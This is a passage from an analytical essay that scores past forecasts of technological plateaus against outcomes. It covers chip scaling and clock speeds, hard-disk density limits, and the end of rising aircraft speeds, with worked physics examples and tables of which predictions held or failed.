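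Kahng's slides also show an older scenario, from 2000, in which clock speeds "without innovation" would reach 2.4 gigahertz in 2008 and 4.8 in 2014. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2014 ran at up to 4.4 gigahertz. The scenario was far closer for 2014 than the forecast that replaced it, but it deserves limited credit because its figure for 2005, 1.7 gigahertz, was less than half the true value. Later editions cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year in 2007 and eventually to 4%.

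The roadmap's numbers can be defended as targets for suppliers, and Kahng himself listed "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the roadmap's tensions. But Intel's executives were telling the public what it would be able to buy. The clock-speed stall therefore counts as a missed plateau, even though engineers at Intel and IBM had correctly described its cause.

### Claims that the law was ending

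Heat was only one of the reasons people gave for expecting Moore's law to end. In his 1995 talk, Moore worried more about money. A typical piece of factory equipment had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and he thought finance would increasingly control the pace of progress. Byte's *Limits of computing* (1997) reported that a growing number of commentators expected factory costs to flatten Moore's curve "into a plateau".

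The 1999 edition of the industry roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" by 2005. The roadmap used red to mark requirements that nobody knew how to meet, and many of these applied once features shrank below 100 nanometres.

*Clock Rate versus IPC* (2000), by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, argued that the performance of conventional processors would soon grow much more slowly, because clock speeds would improve less and signals would take too long to cross the chip's wires. The course notes *Clock Rate Vs. IPC* give the paper's forecast as 12.5% a year, compared with 55% before. For their standard textbook, the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson later measured actual growth of 52% a year until 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% until 2018. The paper correctly predicted a slowdown but expected it too early, so performance rose about 32-fold between 2000 and 2018,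 where the forecast implied about eightfold.

In December 2002, the physicist Laszlo Kish argued in *End of Moore's law* that random electrical noise from heat would corrupt signals as circuits shrank and voltages fell. He predicted that memory size and clock frequency would stop growing within six to eight years. Dumé (2002) noted in *Noise threatens Moore's Law* that some experts expected the law to hold for another two decades. In *Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?*, Kish and Li (2005) declared miniaturization "close to the saturation limit" and cited Intel's supposed failure to make 65-nanometre chips, but Intel was selling them within about a year.

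A National Academies volume from about 2003 reported that many expected "conventional scaling" to end before 2017, perhaps as early as 2010. The word "conventional" left room for progress through new designs. In 2011 Intel announced that it would replace the flat transistor with one that stands up from the surface like a fin and leaks less current, and its competitors later did the same.

The Simons Foundation wrote in 2020 that features narrower than 5 nanometres would probably be impossible because of tunnelling. Chipmakers now sell "3-nanometre" processes, but these names no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. The closest lines on a chip are still much more than 5 nanometres apart, so nobody has yet tested the claim.

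| Claim | Reason | Measure | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1975 | Little empty space left | Components per chip | Held for the component only | Held for the component only |
| Moore, 1995 | Factory cost | Pace of density growth | Failed | Failed |
| Byte, 1997 | Factory cost | Transistor density | Failed | Failed |
| Industry roadmap, 1999 | Leakage, missing materials | Transistor density | Held for the component only | Held for the component only |
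| Agarwal and colleagues, 2000 | Slow wires, smaller clock gains | Performance of one processor | Open | Held for the component only |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | Heat | Processor performance | Held for the component only | Held for the component only |
| Kish, 2002 | Noise | Clock speed | Held | Held |
| Kish, 2002 | Noise | Memory size | Open | Failed |
| National Academies, about 2003 | End of conventional scaling | Transistor density | Open | Held for the component only |
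| Kish and Li, 2005 | Noise and heat | Miniaturization | Failed | Failed |
| Simons Foundation, 2020 | Tunnelling | Feature size | Open | Open |

Kish's two rows come from a single sentence. He correctly predicted that clock speed would stop growing exponentially, but leakage and heat ended that growth before noise could. The forecasters in this table also did better than those in the lithography table. Several named a specific part or method, such as the flat transistor or the ever-faster single processor, and those did stall.

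Both forecasts based on factory cost failed, because sales grew enough to pay for the factories. The industry got used to such warnings. In a public conversation, Gelsinger reminded Moore of his prediction, many years earlier, that the law would end, and added "We didn't listen to you" (Moore and Gelsinger (2007)). Mark Bohr, also of Intel, liked to say that the end of Moore's law "is always 10 years away" (*Moore on Moore*).

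### The verdict in 2026 depends on the measure

Jensen Huang, the head of the graphics-chip maker Nvidia, has said that "Moore's law has finished". *The pace of progress 4 years later* reviews the evidence about four years after its writer quoted that sentence in late 2021. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, since he sells an alternative to the conventional processor, but he is also one of the largest buyers of advanced chips.

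The review found that the transistor density of the best chips on sale had risen by only about 35%, whereas doubling every two years would have quadrupled it. The review concluded that the evidence favoured a real slowdown, but noted that the earlier leader had been ahead of the trend and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had begun making a denser generation that was not yet in products.

Growth in memory density has slowed more. The newest processes from TSMC and Intel increase the density of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, by less than 20% after a long gap. DRAM, a computer's main memory, now takes about ten years to double in density. The industry roadmap has also delayed lines with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance from one line to the next) from 2028 to 2033. According to the roadmap, this is partly because of demand for other improvements, such as moving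 the power wiring to the back of the chip, which saves area without finer lines.

People in the industry disagree about whether the cost per transistor is still falling. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures showing that it had stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which went into production around 2011. Huang had similarly said in 2022 that chips would no longer get cheaper. But a chart Intel published in 2017 showed the cost per transistor still falling. Both can be right, because Intel was describing its own manufacturing costs, while Google pays the prices other manufacturers charge.

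Computation per dollar on graphics processors has kept rising. These chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, so they benefit from extra transistors without needing a faster clock. The research group Epoch AI found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and its later data on AI chips show a similar rate of about 30% a year. Part of the recent gain comes from circuits specialized for AI and from rounding numbers more coarsely, so the newer calculations aren't quite equivalent to the older ones.

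| Measure | Recent trend | Verdict on "Moore's law has finished", five years on |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Still rising, well below the old rate | Open |
| Clock speed | Almost flat since about 2005 | Held, but old news by 2021 |
| Performance of one processor core | Still rising, much more slowly than before 2003 | Failed |
| Cost per transistor | Flat on Google's figures, falling on Intel's | Open |
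| Computation per dollar on graphics processors | Doubling every two to three years | Failed |

Moore's original law concerned the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component, so density and cost per transistor together come closest to what he meant. Buyers of AI chips care mostly about the last row, while people whose programs can't be split between cores care about the third row.

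### Eighteen times as many researchers

These trends describe progress per year, not per unit of research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number grew 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, which means that research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

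One weakness of the estimate is that some of the spending went into making chips cheaper, cooler or more reliable, which a transistor count doesn't measure. But only a very large error could account for the whole factor of 18.

For four decades, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a nearly constant exponential rate, but sustaining that rate took more and more research. Forecasters who pointed to rising difficulty were right about it, but they wrongly assumed that companies would not pay for the extra research.

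If the research budget stopped growing while productivity kept halving every ten years, the doubling time would rise from two years to four after a decade, so progress would slow without stopping. The slowdown might be gentler if productivity depends on how far the technology has already advanced rather than on how much time has passed.

Spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Moore calculated in 1995 that the semiconductor industry, at its growth rate at the time, would account for 1% of world output by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He said he would be surprised if its share ever went much above 1%.

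## Hard disks: the predicted density limit

During the 1990s, the number of bits on each square inch of a hard disk grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip. In 1997 three researchers calculated a ceiling for this density, and disks passed it in the early 2000s. Growth fell from more than 40% a year to less than 10% after about 2010, when the density was well over ten times the supposed ceiling.

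### Why grains can be too small

A hard disk's surface carries a thin film of tiny cobalt-alloy crystals, or grains. Each grain is a magnet that can point in one of two opposite directions. A head flying just above the surface writes a bit by applying a magnetic field that makes a patch of grains point the same way. A sensor in the head reads the bit by detecting the patch's magnetic field.

Grains are irregular, so a bit made of only a few has ragged edges and gives a noisy signal. *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (Plumer, van Ek and Cain, 2012) states that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of grains per bit. Engineers who want smaller bits therefore need smaller grains. Halving every dimension quadruples density but reduces the volume of each grain to an eighth.

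The volume matters because heat can reverse a grain. The energy needed to do this is K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K measures how strongly the material resists reversal. The thermal energy available is k × T, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. On average a grain keeps its direction for:

time = (1 ÷ f) × e^(KV ÷ kT)

Here f is the number of chances to flip per second, between a billion and a trillion. Designers want KV to be at least 60 times kT at a drive's working temperature of about 340 kelvin (67°C).

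If f is a billion, the average grain with a ratio of 60 holds its direction for 3.6 billion years. Shrinking each of its dimensions by 20% reduces the ratio to about 31 and the time to six hours. Halving the original dimensions reduces the ratio to 7.5 and the time to two millionths of a second. The superparamagnetic limit is the point where grains become too small to hold their direction. A ratio of 40 would already give an average of about seven years, but designers leave a margin because some grains are smaller than average and neighbouring bits can make a grain easier to flip.

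Engineers can also choose a material with a higher K, but then the head must produce a stronger field to write on it. Plumer and colleagues report that the best magnetic material for heads came into use in the late 1990s and that nothing stronger was suitable. Improving any two of grain size, data stability and writability therefore makes the third harder to achieve.

### The ceiling of 36 gigabits

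In 2000, two IBM researchers, Thompson and Best, listed earlier predicted limits of 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* and called them "dismal failures". By then, the best disks had reached nearly a hundred times the highest of those limits. They thought the earlier forecasters had based their limits on engineering difficulties, and that the problem with heat was more fundamental.

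Charap, Lu and He ran simulations at Carnegie Mellon University for *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities* (1997) and projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch. They assumed longitudinal recording, in which the grains' magnetization lies flat along the surface, and took the strength of available heads and the required signal quality as given. Other researchers applied the same physics with different assumptions and got much higher figures. *The Feasibility of Magnetic Recording at 1 Terabit per Square Inch* (2000) considered a density nearly 30 times as high.

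Two of the assumptions that changed were error correction and the shape of the bit. Better codes let a drive recover data from a noisier signal, so each bit needed fewer grains. Thompson and Best expected this to double density. Bits are wide across the track and short along it, and most of the noise comes from grains on the long edges. Squarer bits have less edge for their area, so they can use larger, more stable grains. Figures from Seagate's Trantham (2026) show bits ten times as wide as long at 10 gigabits per square inch and four times as wide at 1,000.

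The warning helped bring this about. According to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, Mark Kryder of Carnegie Mellon started a joint industry project in response. His team confirmed that the problem was real and proposed ways to delay it until about 100 gigabits, mainly by increasing the density of tracks faster than the density of bits along each track.

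Materials improved as well. In 2001 IBM introduced a film with two layers magnetized in opposite directions. Their fields partly cancel, so the head picks up the signal of a thin film, while the grains have the heat resistance of a thicker one. Science News reported densities of 60 gigabits per square inch in disks on sale and 100 in Seagate's laboratory, both with longitudinal recording. Disks had therefore passed the predicted limit before the recording direction changed. Evans, Chantrell and colleagues (2011), in *Thermally induced error*, attribute this mainly to error correction and more precise positioning of the heads, which Charap and colleagues had not anticipated.

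Perpendicular recording, which reached the market in 2005, orients the magnetization at right angles to the disk surface. A soft magnetic layer under the recording film acts as part of the head, so the grains sit inside the gap, where the field is strongest. This lets the head write on materials with a higher anisotropy constant, K. Neighbouring bits also help to stabilize one another, whereas in longitudinal recording they destabilize one another.

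Engineers had known about perpendicular recording since the early days of disks. Thompson and Best thought it offered no advantage at the densities of 2000, and that any firm switching to it would fall fatally behind while rivals doubled their density every eighteen months. They expected it to raise the density limit set by heat by a factor of two to four. Disks using it went from 130 to 520 gigabits per square inch in under four years, a fourfold increase, and density was still rising.

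### From 100% a year to 8.5%

| Period | Growth in density per year | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1991 | About 40% | Smaller heads and grains |
| 1991 to the late 1990s | 60% | More sensitive read heads, more competition |
| Late 1990s to the early 2000s | 100% | Still more sensitive heads, better films |
| About 2006–2010 | 40–50% | Perpendicular recording |
| 2012–2025 | 8.5% | Overlapping tracks, then heat-assisted recording |

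The first figure comes from Plumer and colleagues. Tom's Hardware gives 25% for the early decades, but growth that slow could not have taken disks from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to the densities of the 1990s. The last figure comes from *Data Storage Trends*, by IBM's Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), which puts the densest disk of 2025 at about 2,130 gigabits per square inch. Density was 744 gigabits in 2011, and growth of 40% a year would have raised it to about 83,000 by 2025, nearly forty times the actual figure.

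Rosenthal (2016), an engineer who writes about long-term data storage, calculated that disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have cost if the old trend had continued from 2010. He dates the slowdown to 2010, a year before the floods in Thailand that damaged disk factories and that many people blamed for the high prices.

The density of flash memory, which stores data in chips, grew by 31% a year between 2012 and 2025, largely because makers stacked the memory cells in layers. Flash is now almost nine times as dense as disk, but it costs about $70 per terabyte (a trillion bytes), compared with $15 for disk, so it has not replaced disks for bulk storage.

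### Who forecast the slowdown

Thompson and Best predicted the slowdown in hard disk density growth ten years before it began. They expected "trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten", after which growth would slow but not end abruptly. They thought the growth rate would fall substantially as disks reached ten to a hundred times the density of 2000, or about 100 to 1,000 gigabits per square inch. The slowdown began at a little over 500 gigabits per square inch.

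Thompson and Best reached this forecast by listing the ways around the heat limit and estimating how much each would increase density. Better materials, squarer bits and stronger error correction would take longitudinal recording to between 100 and 200 gigabits. Perpendicular recording would multiply that by two to four, to 800 gigabits at most. Disks later passed 800, but by then density was growing slowly. Thompson and Best also said that growth might speed up first, which it did. White, writing for the American Physical Society in 2001, reported growth of more than 100% a year.

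Other warnings came much later. By his own account in *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), written after the slowdown had started, Rosenthal had been predicting a marked slowdown since just before the 2011 floods. In *Future Storage Landscape* (September 2012), IBM's Fontana forecast growth of about 20% a year, with heat among the reasons, but even this was too high. IHS analysts, reported in eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density*, expected 1,800 gigabits by 2016, which disks reached only in the 2020s.

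Kryder made the opposite mistake from Charap and predicted too much growth. His forecast for 2020 implied about 20 terabytes on each platter, the disk inside a drive. In November 2014 The Register (2014) calculated that this would take a 44-fold rise in density in six years and wrote, correctly, that "it isn't going to happen". Disk density had passed one predicted limit after another for decades, and Kryder, who had organized the work on the latest one, expected this to continue.

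### Heat-assisted recording, sixteen years late

Much of the optimism rested on heat-assisted recording. A laser in the head warms a spot less than 50 nanometres wide, which makes the magnetic grains there easy to flip. After the head writes the bit, the spot cools and the grains become very hard to flip. This lets makers use small grains of a material that no head could write on without heating.

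A 2008 Seagate road map showed heat-assisted recording taking over from about 2009. By 2013 Seagate was promising it for 2014, and Western Digital was promising it for 2016. In 2016 Seagate moved its date to 2017. Rosenthal (2018) collected these dates and reported a newer plan for a 48-terabyte drive in 2023 and perhaps 100 terabytes by 2025 or 2026. Seagate began shipping heat-assisted drives in quantity in early 2025, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (Rosenthal, 2026). It had first demonstrated the method 23 years earlier.

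While they waited, manufacturers extended perpendicular recording by overlapping the tracks like roof shingles. This fits more data on each disk, but changing any of it means rewriting a whole block of tracks.

Seagate was shipping 40-terabyte drives by early 2026. A Chinese news report, 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026), put heat-assisted drives at 40% of the company's shipments of high-capacity drives for data centres that July. Seagate plans to start testing 50-terabyte drives with customers in late 2027 and to ship them in 2028. Even if it keeps to this schedule, capacity will grow by about 12% a year, so the old rates will not return.

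### Firms that saw different limits

Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) examined how individual disk makers dealt with limits, including those of the read-write head. Early heads had cores of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and later ones used thin metal films. IBM was among the first to switch to thin films, but Fujitsu and Hitachi kept refining ferrite and reached densities far above those at which IBM had switched.

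Improvement in ferrite heads followed an S-curve, but the curve flattened at different levels in different firms. Christensen concluded that engineers who thought a component was near its limit moved their effort to its successor, and the old component then stopped improving at their firm. The lithography engineers Henderson studied had similarly mistaken the working values of their day for permanent ones. Firms that switched early gained no clear advantage over those that stayed with ferrite. Thin films eventually replaced ferrite everywhere, so the limit was real, but a plateau at one firm was poor evidence of where it lay.

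Disk makers still disagree in this way. Western Digital executives said in Tom's Hardware's *WD Innovation Day 2026 press Q&A transcript* (2026) that the company plans to extend perpendicular recording to 60 terabytes. The company argues in *The HAMR Future* that heat-assisted recording is worth its extra cost and risk only at 40 terabytes and above. It has a commercial reason to say so, since Seagate adopted heat-assisted recording first.

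Christensen's mechanism does not explain the slowdown after 2010 very well. Manufacturers predicted rapid growth in their road maps, and Seagate kept funding heat-assisted recording through more than two decades of delay. Belief in a limit did not make the companies stop, though market conditions may have contributed to the slowdown, as *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) suggests.

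### Scoring the ceiling and the slowdown

A forecast of a slowdown "held" in this table if growth fell at least as far as the forecaster expected. Claims made from 2011 on are less than twenty years old, so their last column uses evidence up to 2026.

| Claim | Prediction | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charap and colleagues, 1997 | Ceiling of 36 gigabits | Open | Failed |
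| Thompson and Best, 2000 | Longitudinal recording ends at 100–200 gigabits | Open | Held for the component only |
| Thompson and Best, 2000 | Growth slows between 100 and 1,000 gigabits | Open | Held |
| Rosenthal, 2011 | Growth slows markedly | Held | Held so far |
| Evans and colleagues, 2011 | Ceiling of 15,000–20,000 gigabits | Open | Open |
| Fontana, 2012 | Growth slows to about 20% a year | Held | Held so far |
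| Snowmass report, 2013 | Exponential growth in capacity per dollar is over | Open | Open |

The limit predicted by Charap and colleagues counts as "open" at five years because disks were only just reaching it, at 36 gigabits per square inch, in 2002. Longitudinal recording did later reach a limit, but at roughly three times that density, so the claim still fails.

The Snowmass claim is hard to score because of its wording. Lauhoff and Shahidi found that the cost per terabyte fell by 13% a year between 2012 and 2025, which is still exponential improvement. If the physicists meant that the old, much faster rate had ended, they were right.

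Evans and colleagues based their ceiling on a different problem. Heating a grain also weakens its magnetization, so the head's field acts on it less strongly, and random thermal motion leaves some grains pointing the wrong way. They assumed a write field of 1 tesla, about what heads of the time could produce, and acknowledged that a much stronger field would raise the limit. If density had grown 40% a year, disks would have reached this ceiling by about 2020. At 8.5% a year, they will not reach it until the late 2040s.

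## Aircraft: the propeller's limit and the end of rising speeds

Aircraft speed has plateaued twice, and experts foresaw the first plateau much better than the second. In the 1930s, aerodynamicists worked out that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound, and jets soon took aircraft past that limit. In the 1960s, planners expected most long-distance passengers to be flying faster than sound within a generation, but today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as those of 1960.

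### Why propellers fail near the speed of sound

A moving aircraft sends out pressure pulses that travel at the speed of sound. At low speeds the pulses run well ahead of the aircraft, so the air has time to move aside. As the aircraft speeds up, the pulses bunch together in front of it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains that at the speed of sound they merge into a shock wave, an almost instantaneous jump in pressure. Drag rises sharply and the wings lose lift.

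A propeller runs into this trouble before the rest of the aircraft does. Its blades are small wings that move forward with the aircraft while also turning around the hub, and because these two motions are at right angles:

tip speed = √(forward speed² + rotational speed²)

If a propeller's tips turn at 500 miles per hour and the aircraft flies at 250, the tips move through the air at 559. If the aircraft flies at 450, they move at 673, which is faster than sound at airliners' cruising altitude (about 660 miles per hour, compared with 760 at sea level).

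Engineers at NACA, the American agency that later became NASA, measured the loss. In *The Effect of Compressibility on Eight Full-Scale Propellers*, Biermann and Hartman found that efficiency in take-off and climb began to fall when the tips reached 50% to 70% of the speed of sound, and fell faster beyond that. Steeper blades helped, because they let the propeller turn more slowly for a given flight speed. In *Investigation of the NACA 4-(5)(08)-03 Two-Blade Propeller*, Delano and Carmel (1949) used them to delay the loss until flight speed reached 71% of the speed of sound, or about 470 miles per hour at high altitude.

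Propellers lose efficiency at high speeds, but they still work. In 1960 the Soviet Tu-114, a large turboprop, set a record of 545 miles per hour with blade tips moving faster than sound. Piston-engined aircraft, however, have gained little speed since the 1930s. A German racer reached 469 miles per hour in April 1939, and the record in 2017 was 531, a gain of 13% in 78 years.

### Did the forecast produce the jet?

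The historian Edward Constant used this case to define a "presumptive anomaly" in *The origins of the turbojet revolution* (1980). The term describes a technology that still works well, although science indicates that it will fail under future conditions or that something quite different would do much better. The propeller of 1935 fits the definition. It was still improving, but that year the world's leading aerodynamicists met at the Volta Congress in Rome and seriously discussed flight at or above the speed of sound, which no propeller aircraft could reach.

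Constant argued that this knowledge led to the turbojet, but NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023) disputes that. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany invented the turbojet independently, and the book finds little evidence that either man was worried about propeller tips. According to the book, both wanted a simpler engine. Piston engines had accumulated extra cylinders, superchargers to compress thin air and coolers for the superchargers, while a turbojet needed little more than a compressor, a burner and a turbine. Von Ohain thought the congress should have frightened engine makers, but they ignored it.

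*Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of NACA's Langley laboratory, is closer to Constant and gives most of the credit to aerodynamicists. Whittle's reasons fit both accounts. He pointed out that cold air at high altitude makes a gas turbine more efficient and that forward speed helps compress the incoming air. Both are advantages in fast, high flight, where propellers do worst, even if he did not start from the propeller's limit. That limit explains the jet's success better than its invention.

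### The case against the gas turbine

Aerodynamicists were right about the propeller's limit, but many engine experts underestimated its successor, the jet engine. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards reported that jet propulsion had "no prospect whatsoever" of practical value. He calculated that at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed then being considered, a jet would burn four or five times as much fuel (the two NASA histories give different figures) as a piston engine with a propeller.

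A standard formula shows why the speed he chose mattered so much. The share of the energy in the moving air that actually pushes the aircraft is:

efficiency = 2 ÷ (1 + exhaust speed ÷ flight speed)

A propeller that drives air back at 300 mph is 91% efficient at a flight speed of 250 mph. A jet with an exhaust speed of 1,200 mph is only 34% efficient at 250 mph, but 59% efficient at 500 mph. Buckingham also assumed that aircraft turbines would be as heavy as industrial ones. *Exploring Unknown Technology* attributes his error to his assumptions rather than his analysis.

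Langley accepted his conclusion and did little work on jets for more than a decade. In January 1939 one of its engineers, Eastman Jacobs, had the problem reworked for a speed of 500 miles per hour. By April 1940 the laboratory's senior engineers agreed that jet propulsion deserved new experiments, although they had in mind a hybrid with a piston engine rather than a turbojet.

The Air Ministry told Whittle in 1929 that no existing material could withstand the heat and stress inside a gas turbine, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002). The ministry was nevertheless funding its own work on a turbine to drive a propeller. In his lecture *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), Whittle explained that critics expected losses in the turbine and compressor to leave almost no useful power at the temperatures metals could stand.

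To see the critics' point, suppose a perfect turbine would produce 100 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 50. If both are 70% efficient, the turbine produces 70 and the compressor needs 71, so the engine cannot keep itself running. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine produces 80 and the compressor needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5 units to drive the aircraft. The critics assumed the low efficiencies of their day were inevitable, but Whittle was convinced he could improve them a great deal.

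The best-known verdict came from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In the passage usually quoted, dated 10 June 1940, the committee put aircraft piston engines at 1.1 pounds per horsepower and the lightest possible gas turbines at 13 to 15. It considered closing that gap "beyond the realm of possibility with existing materials". Aircraft were a side issue, however. *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950) recounts that the Navy had asked the committee about ships and that, after almost two years, the committee recommended that the Navy start a gas-turbine programme.

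A jet had flown more than nine months earlier, on 27 August 1939, when von Ohain's engine powered a Heinkel 178, but the Germans kept it secret. The engine produced about 1,100 pounds of thrust, equivalent to 880 horsepower at 300 miles per hour. By the committee's figure, an engine of that power would have weighed at least 11,000 pounds, yet the whole aircraft weighed about 4,400 pounds fully loaded.

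The committee made the same mistake as the lithography engineers. It seems to have taken its figure from industrial gas turbines, which at the time weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower, according to McCutcheon (2023), in *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*. Two months after the report, the aircraft maker Jack Northrop offered the Navy a turbine that he calculated would weigh 1.25 pounds per horsepower, and he was willing to guarantee 2. By 1950 Simpson and Sawyer, both naval officers, called 2 pounds a conservative figure for a turbine adapted from an aircraft engine. They also explained that aircraft designers had more freedom to save weight because a working life of 500 hours was acceptable in an aircraft but not in other uses.

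British engineers were more optimistic once they had a working engine. In April 1941, a month before Whittle's engine first flew, people in England told General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Corps, that in ten years no fighter would have a piston engine, and in fifteen years no aircraft would. Arnold wrote that he was enthusiastic but "not super-enthusiastic". The forecast was nearly right for fighters, but many light aircraft still have piston engines.

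### Supersonic travel as the expected next step

With jets, airliner speeds kept rising until about 1960. The table gives approximate cruising speeds.

| Airliner | Entered service | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 180 |
| Lockheed Constellation | 1946 | 300 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 550 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 560 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 1,350 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 560 |

Anyone who extended the trend in the first three rows of the table would have expected supersonic airliners by the 1970s, as governments did. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and its makers forecast sales of about 350. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a better supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected airlines to need about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990. Boeing won the American contract at the end of 1966 with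 a design for Mach 2.7. Boeing also expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel and leave its 747 to carry freight, so it put the 747's cockpit above the main deck to let the nose open for cargo.

Some experts disagreed. Bo Lundberg, who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, argued from the early 1960s that sonic booms and high costs would make supersonic airliners a mistake. In March 1971 Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner before a prototype had flown.

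Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and halved the flight time between New York and London (National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026)). Only British Airways and Air France operated it, with 14 aircraft between them. Military speeds stalled too. The record for crewed jets is still the 2,193 miles per hour that an American SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976.

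### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Supersonic flight was possible, but physics made it expensive. In level flight at a steady speed, an aircraft needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. At cruising speed this ratio was about 17 for a 747 but only about 7 for Concorde, because shock waves add drag, so Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per ton of weight. Concorde had about 100 seats and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 with four times as many passengers. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

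Sonic booms reduced the number of routes open to supersonic aircraft. In 1964 the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. According to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the ban was meant to protect people from booms, not to forbid speed itself, but researchers at the time could not identify a boom level that people would accept.

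High fares limited demand for supersonic travel. If a supersonic ticket costs $2,000 more and saves three and a half hours, it makes sense only for someone who values an hour at more than about $570. Few passengers do, so airlines ordered few aircraft, and manufacturers had to spread the cost of development over few sales.

These causes are hard to separate, but the order of events helps. Congress cancelled the American programme two years before the ban and the rise in oil prices, so neither can have caused the cancellation, although fear of sonic booms contributed to it. The ban also left ocean routes open, yet only two airlines bought Concorde. It therefore seems that operating cost and weak demand mattered most, and that the noise rules removed much of the remaining market.

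AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists physical limits, costs, regulation and shifts in research effort among the possible causes of plateaus. It also dates stalls in the crewed altitude and land speed records to about 1970.

### Cheaper, safer and no faster

Airliners continued to improve in other ways. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the average fuel burn of new jets, adjusted for how much they carry and how far, fell by 41% between 1970 and 2019. Part of this reduction came from engines with a large fan at the front, which push more air backwards at a lower speed. By the efficiency formula above, this saves fuel at subsonic speeds, but a large fan also adds drag, which makes it a poor choice for supersonic flight. Engine makers who pursued fuel economy were therefore making engines less suited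 to faster airliners.

Safety improved far more. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. American passengers also paid roughly half as much per mile, after inflation, in the late 2010s as in 1980. A forecaster in 1965 who measured aviation's progress by speed would have missed these gains.

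### A second attempt in 2025 and 2026

Several projects are testing whether aircraft speeds can rise again. In January 2025 the XB-1, a small test aircraft from the American company Boom Supersonic, became the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). It used a technique called Mach cutoff, in which an aircraft flies high and only a little faster than sound, so that its boom bends upwards in the warmer air below and never reaches the ground. NASA's X-59 instead has a shape that should soften the boom to a "thump" (AIN, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026).

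American rules are changing as well. In June 2025 an executive order directed the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, and a year later the agency proposed to replace it with a noise limit. Under the proposal, the pressure of the boom at the surface could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of what Concorde produced at cruising speed. The ban remains in force until the FAA issues a final rule. A bill to lift it passed the House in March 2026 and later cleared a Senate committee (AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate*).

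Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde but without its afterburners, which used a lot of fuel. In November 2026 the company ran the core of its engine for the first time, on the second attempt (InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026)). The core will first be used in a turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres (Kardoudi (2026), in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). Boom had aimed to have Overture ready in 2029, but United Airlines' head, Scott Kirby, said in October that "it's going to take longer" (EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026)).

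A new rule would remove one of the reasons speeds stopped rising, but it would not change fuel costs or demand. If airlines still bought few supersonic aircraft, that would strengthen the case that economics mattered more than regulation.

### Scoring both stories

| Claim | Prediction | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckingham, 1923 | Jets will never be practical | Held | Failed |
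| Aerodynamicists, 1935 | Propellers cannot reach the speed of sound | Open | Held for the component only |
| National Academy committee, 1940 | Gas turbines are too heavy for aircraft | Failed | Failed |
| Lundberg, early 1960s | Supersonic airliners will not pay | Open | Held |
| FAA, 1960s | About 500 supersonic airliners by 1990 | Open | Failed |

The aerodynamicists had never said that aircraft speed would stop rising, so they were right about both the propeller and the wider measure.

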